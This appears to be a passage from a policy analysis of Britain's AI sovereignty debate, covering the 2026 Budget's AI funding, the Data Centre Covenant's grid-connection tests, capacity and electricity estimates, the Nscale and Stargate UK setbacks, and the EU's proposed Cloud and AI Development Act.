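UKAI does not seem to have commented publicly on the Budget after Healey delivered it. Its warning came two days after the Treasury announced most of the money, so its view of that money was already clear. Koopman quoted Flagg's complaint that Britain had excellent AI companies but "no Sovereign AI strategy to help them thrive". The £64 million Healey added on Budget day went to security, which would have given Flagg little reason to change his mind.

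Other executives were fairly positive about the money but less sure how the government would use it. Tarek Nseir, co-founder of the AI consultancy Valliance, welcomed the attention to safety but told Koopman that businesses needed clearer guidance. Callegari (2026), in *Autumn Budget 2026*, quoted Nik Kairinos of RAIDS AI, who called the "half a billion pounds" for AI safety and security encouraging. That figure is close to the £479 million in the table. Kairinos wanted companies to get help keeping records of what their AI does, monitoring it for unusual behaviour and making sure people still supervise it. His company sells AI monitoring, so he would benefit, but better records would also make it easier for a hospital to test a replacement for its AI.

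Ritam Gandhi, who runs the software developer Studio Graphene, supported the measures for founders and asked for continued investment in AI capability. Tony Kounnis, whose company Face Int UK works in facial recognition, called the lack of support for that technology a "glaring oversight".

None of the three executives Callegari quoted on AI asked for a sovereign AI strategy. This suggests that the demand came from a smaller part of the industry than City AM's reference to "tech bosses" implied, although the three were answering broad questions about the Budget and may not oppose such a strategy.

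### The 10 Year Plan and the Spending Review

Healey said the government would continue its new approach in a 10 Year Plan for Britain and a Spending Review in 2027. He did not promise a sovereign AI strategy in either, though ministers could use either to produce one. Cosine and the other signatories had asked for a ten-year AI strategy, which would fit naturally in a national plan covering the same period.

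The Spending Review may matter more, because it sets departments' budgets for several years. The Treasury could, for example, give the health department money to test backup AI suppliers and require it to report how many hospitals had tested them. It could also give one minister control of AI money that several departments now hold. Without such decisions, departments could easily ignore a chapter on AI in the 10 Year Plan.

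Healey also named public service procurement as one of the big challenges the Budget would tackle. Public bodies spend billions of pounds a year on technology, so changes to procurement could help British AI firms more than adding another £60 million to the fund would.

Koopman reported that ministers will also consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches and how to stop companies selling insecure technology. If suppliers had to pay more of the cost of attacks made through their software, they would have a stronger reason to secure it. A hospital would benefit whether its supplier was British or American. But the consultation is about breaches, so a hospital might still have no claim against a supplier that withdrew its model.

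## Building AI data centres in Britain

Developers who want to build AI data centres in Britain can wait years for a grid connection. On Budget day the government offered them faster connections in return for commitments to local people, the environment and national security. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets out the terms.

### The covenant's five tests

The government encourages every data centre to meet the five tests. "Strategic" data centres must meet them to qualify for help, and some of the tests are stricter for these centres.

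| Test | What the government asks of all data centres | What it adds for strategic ones |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Pay any energy costs they create and make credible commitments for the grid capacity they request | Nothing specific |
| Local communities | Pay the contributions that planning rules already require | A Local Benefit Plan of "substantial investment", developed with the community |
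| Environment | Design new sites to use energy and water efficiently, and reuse waste heat where somebody nearby wants it | Annual reports on energy, water, emissions and heat |
| Jobs and suppliers | Create local jobs, fund apprenticeships and prioritise British suppliers | A "meaningful contribution" to British AI hardware, from the most important sites |
| Security | Give public services secure access to computing power, work with the National Cyber Security Centre, share information and join government exercises | Nothing specific |

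The security test has the most to do with sovereignty. Its exercises are about prioritising essential services, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). This presumably means practising for a shortage of computing power, when a hospital's records system would have to come before a retailer's chatbot. But the test doesn't specify how much computing power public services should get or what they would pay, so a hospital can't yet plan around it.

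The government can reserve grid connections for qualifying projects, including capacity that other projects give up. It will work with the National Energy System Operator, which runs the electricity system, to find places with spare capacity before 2030. It will also help strategic projects take over connection contracts from other data centres. A few "exceptionally strategic" sites may generate their own electricity until the grid can supply them. Narayan will chair a new Ministerial Control Centre, with support from Treasury and energy ministers.

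Developers don't know which projects will qualify, because the government has not yet defined "strategic". PublicTechnology (2025) reported that the 2025 Budget had already promised a plan to take forward only "the most strategic and credible projects". Lawyers warned in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* that uncertainty about the conditions could complicate developers' decisions.

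### Whether Britain needs 6 GW

The Treasury estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts (GW) of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. Capacity is the most power a data centre can draw at once, and 1 GW is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), puts Britain's current capacity at about 2 GW across data centres of every kind, including those that store emails and run shopping websites.

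The briefing also describes the 6 GW as capacity for all data centres, while the Treasury applies it to AI alone. Britain would need to triple its capacity in about four years if the briefing is right, but would need considerably more if the 6 GW excludes ordinary data centres.

On paper, developers have planned more than enough data centre capacity. In *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, Alexander (2026) counted nearly 20 GW of planned or announced projects. The construction analysts Barbour ABI counted 173 projects totalling more than 14 GW, according to *173 проекта на 14 ГВт* (2026), from the Russian technology site ServerNews. But Alexander's total fell to 5.3 GW without proposals from estate agents and infrastructure companies, which may be hoping to attract a buyer or tenant.

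Even less is under construction. *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reported an analysis by Science Works that put the share at 13% of planned capacity. At that share, Alexander's highest figure would mean 2.6 GW under construction. Adding the 2.1 GW she found already operating gives 4.7 GW, still short of the target. This is a rough estimate because the two analyses use different data. Developers could also finish more projects by 2030 if they start them soon.

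Science Works also found that more than two-fifths of the planned capacity had no announced tenant. Some developers may have customers they haven't named, but Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, said that demand for British computing power "might be low too". Alexander reports that much of the existing capacity is unused.

The Treasury says 6 GW would protect the national interest, keep Britain "in the conversation internationally" and secure local access to AI models. Protecting the national interest and securing local access are reasons to have some domestic capacity, but they don't explain why the figure is 6 GW instead of 3 or 10. Essential services would probably need only a small part of that. The Isambard-AI supercomputer draws around 5 MW, so 6 GW would power more than a thousand machines of that size. The target makes more sense as an estimate of what a large AI industry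 would use than as the minimum needed to keep hospitals running in a crisis.

### How much electricity it would use

Data centres drawing 6 GW at full power all year would use about 53 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, equal to more than a sixth of the roughly 300 TWh Britain uses annually.

Actual use would be lower. Clark and colleagues estimate that data centres now use about 2.5% of Britain's electricity, or 7.5 TWh a year. Today's 2 GW of capacity would use 17.5 TWh at full power, so data centres draw about 43% of their maximum on average. Operators keep spare machines for failures and busy periods, take equipment offline for maintenance, open large sites in stages, and build space that nobody has rented yet.

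| How hard 6 GW of data centres run | Electricity a year | Share of 300 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Full power all year | 53 TWh | 17.5% |
| 70% of full power | 37 TWh | 12% |
| 43%, like data centres today | 22.5 TWh | 7.5% |

AI data centres will probably run closer to full capacity than ordinary ones, because their chips are too expensive to leave idle. The 70% is a guess, but the two lower rows fit the forecast in the Commons briefing that data centres' electricity use will rise fourfold by 2030, to about 30 TWh. Energy UK's *response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) cites projections that data centres could account for 12% of Great Britain's electricity demand by 2050. Total demand should be much larger by then, because more people will drive electric cars and heat their homes with electricity.

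The covenant's main efficiency target is a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or better. PUE is the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computers use. If the computers need 100 MW, a site with a PUE of 1.3 draws 130 MW, and the extra 30 MW goes on cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. At a PUE of 1.5, it would draw 150 MW. Over a year at full power, the 20 MW difference is about 175 gigawatt-hours, as much as roughly 65,000 homes use.

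The biggest cloud companies already report averages closer to 1.1, so they will meet the target easily. The target applies to a site's design, and a half-empty building can perform worse than its designers intended. PUE also doesn't measure whether the computers are doing anything useful.

PUE also affects what 6 GW means. Developers often count only the power that the computers need, as Alexander does. If the government did the same, 6 GW of computers at a PUE of 1.3 would need 7.8 GW from the grid, and the annual maximum would rise from 53 TWh to 68 TWh.

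### Nscale's data centre at Loughton

Nscale, a British company that builds data centres and rents out computing power, planned to open its first British site in Loughton, Essex, in 2027. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) put the cost at £2 billion. *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that the site was to hold 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips. Microsoft had agreed in 2025 to lease computing capacity there.

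Dina (2026) reported in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* that by July 2026 it was clear the grid could not connect the Loughton site in time, and that the authorities have since told Nscale not to expect power until the 2030s. The Telegraph reported in October that Microsoft had withdrawn, and Microsoft confirmed it on 19 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Pulls Out of UK Data Centre Deal, Setback for AI Ambitions* (2026). The withdrawal left the site without its only publicly announced customer, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).

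The Telegraph did not say why Microsoft left. The obvious explanation is the lack of power, which would have been just as much of a problem for a British customer, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that American customers are unreliable. Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue", said it was still committed to Loughton and began looking at other power sources and other British locations.

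Nscale, a British data-centre company, depends heavily on two American customers. Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of its contracts, according to the filing for its planned stock market flotation, in which it hoped to raise up to $3 billion. Anthropic alone agreed in August to spend $45 billion over six years. This dependence gives Nscale a strong reason to build wherever these customers want computing power, which may not be in Britain. Microsoft, for example, has signed a letter of intent for Nscale's planned campus in West Virginia.

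Investors could also lose confidence in AI. Dina reported that they were already wary of companies like Nscale, many of which borrow heavily to build. Shares in CoreWeave, an American rival, fell 25% in one week in October, and Alexander thinks the company would be very vulnerable if confidence in AI fell. CoreWeave is the only announced tenant of a huge data centre under construction in North Lanarkshire, in one of the government's AI Growth Zones. A fall in American share prices could therefore leave a Scottish data centre empty, even if the American government had no quarrel with Britain.

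A British anchor customer would make such projects safer. The National Cloud Infrastructure Programme might provide one, but public bodies would have to rent a great deal of computing power to replace Microsoft.

### OpenAI's Stargate UK

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, during President Trump's visit to Britain. It planned to work with Nscale and Nvidia to put computing power at several British sites. The most important was Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside, which the government made part of an AI Growth Zone during the visit. OpenAI shelved the project in April 2026, citing British regulation and energy costs.

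Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI apparently never visited the main Stargate UK site before announcing the project. In a Chinese account of the Guardian's investigation, *英国"星际之门"项目被曝为"空头支票"，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), 凤凰网 reported that official records showed no meetings between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. It also reported that Nvidia first met the regional authority five months after the announcement, and that £20 billion of the £30 billion in potential investment the government had advertised was purely hypothetical.

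Anonymous sources familiar with the preparations told the newspaper that the government had rushed the companies into a deal because it wanted something big to announce. Some of them may have wanted to shift the blame. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, though the official records do not mention a meeting. The project had made very little progress at the site.

OpenAI has not cancelled Stargate UK. In July it repeated that it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs could support long-term investment. That statement doesn't commit OpenAI to anything, but it gives ministers a reason to keep the company happy. A government that has promised voters a foreign company's data centre is in a weaker position to negotiate with that company about regulation. There is no evidence that ministers have changed any rules for OpenAI's sake, but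 this kind of pressure is a more ordinary way to lose some independence than an export ban.

The Loughton project had a customer but no power. Stargate UK seems to have got little further than an announcement, and ministers could avoid a repeat of that by counting an investment only once the company has signed contracts for land, power and equipment.

### Power, planning, prices and neighbours

In its November 2025 plan for AI Growth Zones, the UK government identified slow planning and delayed access to power as the biggest barriers to investment. The five zones are in places that can support data centres of more than 500 MW, and projects there get faster connections and cheaper electricity.

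Connections take so long partly because the grid lacks capacity where developers want to build, and partly because speculative projects occupy places in the queue. The covenant supports a plan by the energy regulator, Ofgem, to charge data centres a commitment fee. A developer with a real customer should be willing to pay to keep its place, while one that only hopes to sell the land might drop out. Reassigning connections also helps by taking places from speculative projects, but it doesn't add any capacity. A project that loses its contract to a strategic one has to wait, and new cables and substations still take years to build.

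Ministers want to decide more of the largest planning applications themselves. Developers can already ask to use the system for nationally significant infrastructure, in which a minister decides instead of the local council. Under the government's draft policy, the threshold for this route is 100 MW and ministers start from a presumption in favour of consent. Only one existing data centre, near Cardiff, is that big, but Alexander found that sites above the threshold make up 73% of the capacity that established operators are planning.

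The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) states that the policy would apply only in England and that the consultation on it runs until 8 January 2027. A cross-party committee of MPs began examining the draft on 4 December. The committee's chair, Toby Perkins, said that building more data centres would "come with difficult choices" (UK Parliament, *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence*, 2026).

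Electricity prices are harder for ministers to change. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States, Clark and colleagues report. A 100 MW data centre running at full power uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year. At illustrative prices of 5p per kilowatt-hour in America and 20p in Britain, the annual bill would be £44 million in America and £175 million in Britain. A company training a model has little reason to pay the difference, because it can do the work almost anywhere. A hospital whose records must stay in Britain has less choice, so high prices drive away foreign customers first.

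Local opposition is growing, and the jobs on offer may not be enough to win people over. A £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, should create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. Construction will employ more people, but only temporarily. Neighbours also worry about the water and electricity the sites use.

The covenant's tests on bills and local investment respond to these worries, but the planning policy could undermine them. A council that can refuse permission can insist on a generous Local Benefit Plan. If ministers decide instead, starting from a presumption of consent, the council has much less bargaining power, unless ministers treat a poor plan as a reason to withhold help. Gas turbines would also be hard to reconcile with a promise of the highest environmental standards. The government seems unlikely to retreat. *UK has no plans to slow down AI data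 center construction* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November the growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" and said building would continue.

### What a data centre on British soil secures

The Treasury argues that domestic capacity would give Britain "more options to protect our national interests" if the global supply of computing power tightened. This argument is reasonable, though limited. If demand for AI chips outran production, Britain would be better off with thousands already installed in Essex than waiting for Nvidia to fill an order. British ministers and courts also have far more power over a data centre in Essex than over one in Virginia.

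The objection is that a data centre's location doesn't determine who gets to use it. If Microsoft had leased Loughton, it could have used the chips there to serve customers in Texas. During a shortage, a data centre's owner will normally serve customers with contracts first, then whoever pays most. Alexander found that American companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, dominate the projects under development. None of the covenant's five tests requires British ownership, and an American owner would still have to obey American law.

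How much a data centre in Britain protects a hospital depends on the terms of the hospital's access and on which model the hospital runs there.

| What goes wrong | American-owned site, American closed model | British-owned site, reserved chips and an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres abroad fail | The hospital is probably safe | The hospital is probably safe |
| The world runs short of computing power | It depends on the hospital's contract | The hospital keeps its chips |
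| The American government withdraws the model | The hospital loses it | The hospital keeps its model |
| The American government stops chip exports | Existing chips keep working | Existing chips keep working |
| The site loses power | The hospital needs another site | The hospital needs another site |

If exports stop, chips in Britain help in both columns, which supports the Treasury's argument. But most of the hospital's extra protection comes from the contract and the model. Ownership matters mainly if an American order targets the company that runs the site.

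The government could therefore get much of the security it wants without insisting on British owners. It could give a strategic data centre a faster grid connection if the operator agreed to reserve, say, 5% of its capacity for essential services in an emergency. At a 100 MW site, that would be about as much power as Isambard-AI uses. Other customers could rent the reserved machines the rest of the time if they agreed to give them up at short notice. Public bodies would need an open-weight model ready to run on the reserved machines.

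Operators would probably accept such a condition, because a connection several years earlier is worth far more to them than 5% of their capacity. They would have much less reason to agree once they were connected. Ministers still have to define "strategic" and set the additional criteria, so they can include the condition before granting any connections.

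## The case for partnership, and Europe's sovereignty rules

The main alternative to owning more AI at home is to depend on several friendly countries and stay free to switch between their suppliers. techUK made this case in *Protecting Sovereignty Through Partnership*, a report about the European Union (EU) published on 10 November 2026, two weeks after UKAI's warning. The EU is considering rules that would reserve some public cloud contracts for companies under European control, which could cost British firms business. The report argues that the rules risk confusing a company's nationality with its trustworthiness.

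techUK agrees that Europe relies too much on foreign digital infrastructure, and calls reducing that dependence "legitimate and urgent". But it thinks technology supply chains are too complex for any country or bloc to control, so Europe would gain nothing by restricting partners it can trust. It wants the EU to recognise Britain as one of those partners, and to judge suppliers by technical security instead of nationality.

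These two demands would help different companies. techUK has more than 1,100 members, which employ 1.1 million people and had a combined turnover of £329 billion in 2023, according to techUK's *Digital economy*. Recognition for Britain would mainly help British members that sell to European governments. Technical tests would also help foreign members, because an American cloud provider could then compete for Europe's most sensitive contracts. techUK therefore has a commercial interest in both demands, but only the first is specifically about Britain.

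### How Europe would define a sovereign supplier

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

The act would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the two lower levels, and Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes the highest.

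| Level | What the provider must show | Who assesses it | Could a British company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU establishment, customer data in the EU and basic security | The provider itself | Yes, by setting up in the EU |
| 2 | Extra safeguards against foreign influence | An independent auditor | Possibly |
| 3 | Control from the EU, or from a country the Commission has approved | An independent auditor | Only if the Commission approves Britain |
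| 4 | In effect, hardware and software that Europeans make and control | An independent auditor | Almost certainly not |

Nearly all public bodies would have to use at least level 1. Each member state would also assess which public activities in areas such as defence, justice, health and energy help to preserve public order, and decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. A French hospital might need only level 1 for its appointment reminders but level 3 for its patient records.

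A public body could ignore the levels if it found no suitable service, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would cost disproportionately more. These exemptions could matter a lot, because few European providers can match the American companies' range of services.

The act treats AI that customers use over the internet as a cloud service, but the levels don't apply to the model itself, as Deloitte's *Responding to the new EU Tech Sovereignty Package* explains. A British company that makes software for summarising patient records could therefore license it to a French cloud provider, which would apply for the certificate. The British company would share its revenue with the provider but keep the hospital as a customer.

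A separate rule would affect AI companies more directly. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services or AI systems would have to give bidders some credit for using European technology. The credit could not determine who wins, so a British bidder with a clearly better product should still get the contract.

### Whether Britain could qualify as a trusted country

The Commission could approve a foreign country for level 3 if the country met six conditions. Britain clearly meets some of them, but its security laws could hinder its approval.

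| Condition | Britain's position |
|---|---|
| The EU has accepted its data protection rules | Met |
| It cannot make a provider hand over non-personal data in breach of EU rules | Doubtful, because British investigators have wide powers to demand data |
| It cannot make a provider disrupt a service or enforce sanctions that European law would not accept | Doubtful, although British sanctions largely resemble the EU's |
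| It does not impede the supply of the latest technology | Depends on how the Commission views export controls |
| Its market is open to European cloud services | Met |
| It gives European companies equivalent access to public cloud contracts | Probably met, unless Britain starts to favour its own firms |

The United States would struggle to meet several of these conditions because of the Cloud Act, its sanctions and the export order it issued in June.

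The conditions also weaken techUK's complaint about nationality. At level 3, the Commission would look at what a foreign government can force a company to do, which is a reasonable concern for a hospital. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the approach as based on risk rather than on excluding foreign providers. Level 4 fits techUK's description much better, because the approval process does not cover it.

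Technical tests cannot fully replace these legal ones. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director, who was under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said no, according to the House of Lords Library. A customer can protect stored records by encrypting them and keeping the keys, but the records normally have to be decrypted before an AI model can summarise them. Encryption also doesn't help if the supplier stops providing the service.

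Still, ownership is a crude test. A French cloud company with many American customers would pass but might enforce American sanctions anyway, as British banks may have done in Karim Khan's case. A British company with no American business could be safer, but would fail unless the Commission approved Britain.

### Where the legislation stands

The act is still a proposal, and European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have an equal say over the text and must agree on it. Members of the Parliament said the act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its technology industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

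The act would apply a year after becoming law, and public bodies that had to change provider would then get up to 12 months to do so. If the Parliament and the Council adopted it at the end of 2027, some British suppliers could keep their contracts until late 2029. Britain therefore has time to negotiate, and the Commission held talks with Britain, Japan and Switzerland before it published the proposal.

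The final version could be stricter. The draft would let the Commission require private companies in critical sectors, such as banking and power, to assess and reduce their cloud risks. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reported that even European telecoms companies, which broadly support the act, were wary of mandatory rules for private operators. They would like the extra customers but don't want their own choice of cloud restricted.

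### How far to trust the £22.34 billion

techUK estimates that exclusion from the highest levels would cost the British economy between £19.55 billion and £22.34 billion over five years. The cost would fall on Britain, not on the EU. It works out at roughly £4 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of Britain's annual output.

The total happens to be close to the £20 billion that Cosine and its fellow signatories wanted for sovereign AI over the same number of years. But the two sums measure different things, and spending £20 billion on sovereign AI would not prevent the loss of the other sum.

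techUK also points out that Britain exported £412.8 billion of digitally delivered services in 2025, an estimated 36% of it to the EU. That makes about £149 billion. But digitally delivered services include any service that a company provides remotely, such as insurance or legal advice by email, and most of them have nothing to do with cloud contracts. The estimated annual loss equals about 3% of those exports, which is a better guide to the scale of the problem than the £149 billion.

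The estimate's main assumption is that the EU excludes Britain, although the draft contains a way to approve it for level 3. The cost also depends on how many public contracts end up at the higher levels, which nobody can know until the member states have done their assessments. British firms would lose far less if member states put 5% of their cloud spending there than if they put 30%. The cost depends, too, on whether the excluded companies find other customers or work as subcontractors for European companies.

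The range is surprisingly narrow given how much is undecided. The top figure is only 14% above the bottom one, and techUK gives both to the nearest £10 million. techUK says it did the modelling itself, and its members would benefit if the estimate persuaded the Commission to change the act. The figures are best read as a rough sign that the loss could reach billions of pounds if Britain failed to win approval.

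techUK says the true cost is probably higher, because it left out what British firms would spend to qualify for the lower levels. This is a fair point. A small British cloud company would need a European establishment and European servers to reach even level 1, and might decide that a few contracts weren't worth it.

The cost could be lower. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) expects the act to preserve the status quo. One reason is that the higher levels cover only activities that contribute to public order. If most contracts stay at level 1, most of the market stays open to British companies that set up in the EU.

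*EU Cloud Sovereignty Carries Hidden €115 Billion Price Tag* (Peters, 2026) announced a study that put the cost to Europe at six times the Commission's figure, which implies that the Commission expected about €19 billion. Peters wrote for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, so this estimate deserves at least as much caution as techUK's. The sixfold gap also shows how much these estimates depend on their assumptions.

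### What a British preference would do to exporters

Europe's sixth condition affects UKAI's demand for more public contracts. To get its companies approved for level 3, Britain must give European companies equivalent access to its public cloud contracts. If ministers reserved those contracts for British firms, the Commission could refuse approval. If they did so after approval, the draft would require the Commission to change, suspend or repeal that approval.

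Suppose a British cloud company sells £1 million of services a year to the NHS and £3 million to European ministries that require level 3. If Britain favoured its own suppliers, the company's NHS sales might rise to £2 million, but it could lose all £3 million of its European sales. A start-up with no foreign customers would gain from the same policy and lose nothing, at least until it tried to export. This may explain why a body for British AI businesses and one with many established exporters see the issue differently.

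UKAI has not asked for a formal ownership rule, and much of what it wants would be safe. The condition covers public purchases of cloud services, so it shouldn't prevent the Sovereign AI Fund from buying shares in British companies or giving them computing time. The Bennett School's suggestion of reserving a share of AI procurement for UK-owned firms is riskier, because the European draft counts AI that public bodies use over the internet as a cloud service.

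The word "equivalent" may allow Britain to reserve its most sensitive defence contracts for British suppliers, since the EU could hardly object if it does the same for European ones. Britain could also try Europe's "public order" argument for a few critical services, because the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement allows exceptions to protect public order. Other countries would probably challenge that argument if ministers used it for ordinary office software.

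### Whether Europe's rules make British capacity more necessary

UKAI could reply that Europe's plans prove its point, because Britain cannot count on open markets if a friendly neighbour reserves contracts for its own suppliers. British firms that lose customers in Europe would then need more of them at home. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecoms companies, makes the same argument for European firms. It wants the act to use public demand to create "real market opportunities for European providers".

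This is a good argument about the income of British companies. A start-up might well move its headquarters to Dublin if that let it sell to the public sector in 27 countries, and a British customer could persuade it to stay in Britain. But the NHS cannot replace the European market, because the EU has more than six times Britain's population.

The argument is weaker for hospitals and banks. Europe's rules limit what British companies can sell to European governments, but they don't stop a British hospital from buying a French model or a German cloud service. If the act helps European firms grow, Britain may even gain a large supplier outside American control, which is what it most lacks.

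That could change in a crisis. If computing power became scarce, European governments might put their own hospitals first, and a British hospital with a backup in Frankfurt could be served last. This is another reason to reserve some computing power in Britain for essential services, but it doesn't justify replacing every foreign supplier.

### What partnership would involve

Support for cooperation also comes from outside the companies that want to export. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends "maximising sovereignty by coalition" and calls attempts at self-sufficiency hopeless. It argues that dozens of countries need similar technology for their public services and worry about the same few suppliers, so Britain would waste an opportunity by building "rickety national silos".

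Sharing costs is the clearest advantage of partnership. If training an advanced model costs £1 billion, ten countries could each pay £100 million and keep a copy. No single government could then withdraw the model from the others. But the partners would have to agree on who runs the project, which languages and tasks come first, and who pays for the next version.

Official policy already combines sovereignty with partnership. In its *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*, the UK government promises to favour technologies that support "UK security and sovereignty" and to work with other countries on diversified supply chains. Agreements that would keep a British service running in an emergency are much harder to find than such promises.

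Partnership with the United States is the difficult case. The two countries signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025, and in July 2026 techUK was still helping its members follow the governments' efforts to advance it. The deal did not prevent the June export order, and only suppliers outside American control would protect Britain from another.

Europe could provide some of those suppliers, although it depends on American companies almost as heavily as Britain does. Britain is also outside some of the most practical arrangements in the proposed act. The Commission could buy cloud and AI services jointly for public bodies in several countries. The organisers of these purchases could admit countries applying to join the EU and members of the European Free Trade Association, such as Norway, without a special treaty. Britain is in neither group, so it would probably have to negotiate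 access.

Open-source software is easier to share, because anyone can use and change the code. The Commission would have to run a free catalogue of such software from European public bodies. British hospitals could presumably use the software too, though they would still have to pay engineers to maintain it. *UK needs digital sovereignty strategy*, from the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, urges Britain to follow the EU's lead by using more open-source software and working with other countries.

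### What the public thinks

Cawley (2026) reported on 17 November, in *'Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls'*, that most British people now regard dependence on technology as a national security issue. The finding suggests that UKAI's concern reaches beyond the industry. It doesn't favour UKAI over techUK, because someone who worries about dependence could want either a British supplier or a choice of foreign ones. The result also appeared under a headline that opposed Britain acting alone.

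Poll results on this subject also depend on the question's wording. Many people will agree that relying on foreign technology is a security issue, since agreeing requires no sacrifice. Fewer would probably agree if the question mentioned higher taxes or a worse product in their local hospital.

Earlier polling by Focaldata is more helpful to UKAI, as it found consistent support for limiting foreign ownership of digital infrastructure and for setting national rules free of American or EU influence. It also found that these preferences were becoming more important to how people vote than their views on migration, climate change or the NHS. That is hard to believe in a real election, where few candidates talk about cloud ownership, and it may reflect the choices the pollsters offered. But the polling does suggest that a minister would lose few votes by favouring British suppliers.

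### Where UKAI and techUK disagree

The two trade bodies agree more than their language suggests. Both want to reduce risky dependence and see British technology companies grow, and neither believes that Britain can make everything itself, a point UKAI made in March.

UKAI and techUK differ over what makes a supplier trustworthy and how Britain should treat foreign suppliers. UKAI thinks public contracts should do more to build up British companies. techUK directed its objection to nationality tests at the EU, but it would find similar tests awkward to defend in Britain.

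The parts of Europe's act that are most useful for Britain don't require either body to compromise. Every member state would have to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year of the act taking effect. Governments would have to reassess every two years which public services need more protection from foreign interference and disruption, and consider whether those services should use more than one provider. Britain could copy all of this without closing any contracts to foreign bidders. UKAI would get a national strategy, the Council for Science and Technology would get much of its map, and techUK's exporters would have nothing to fear.
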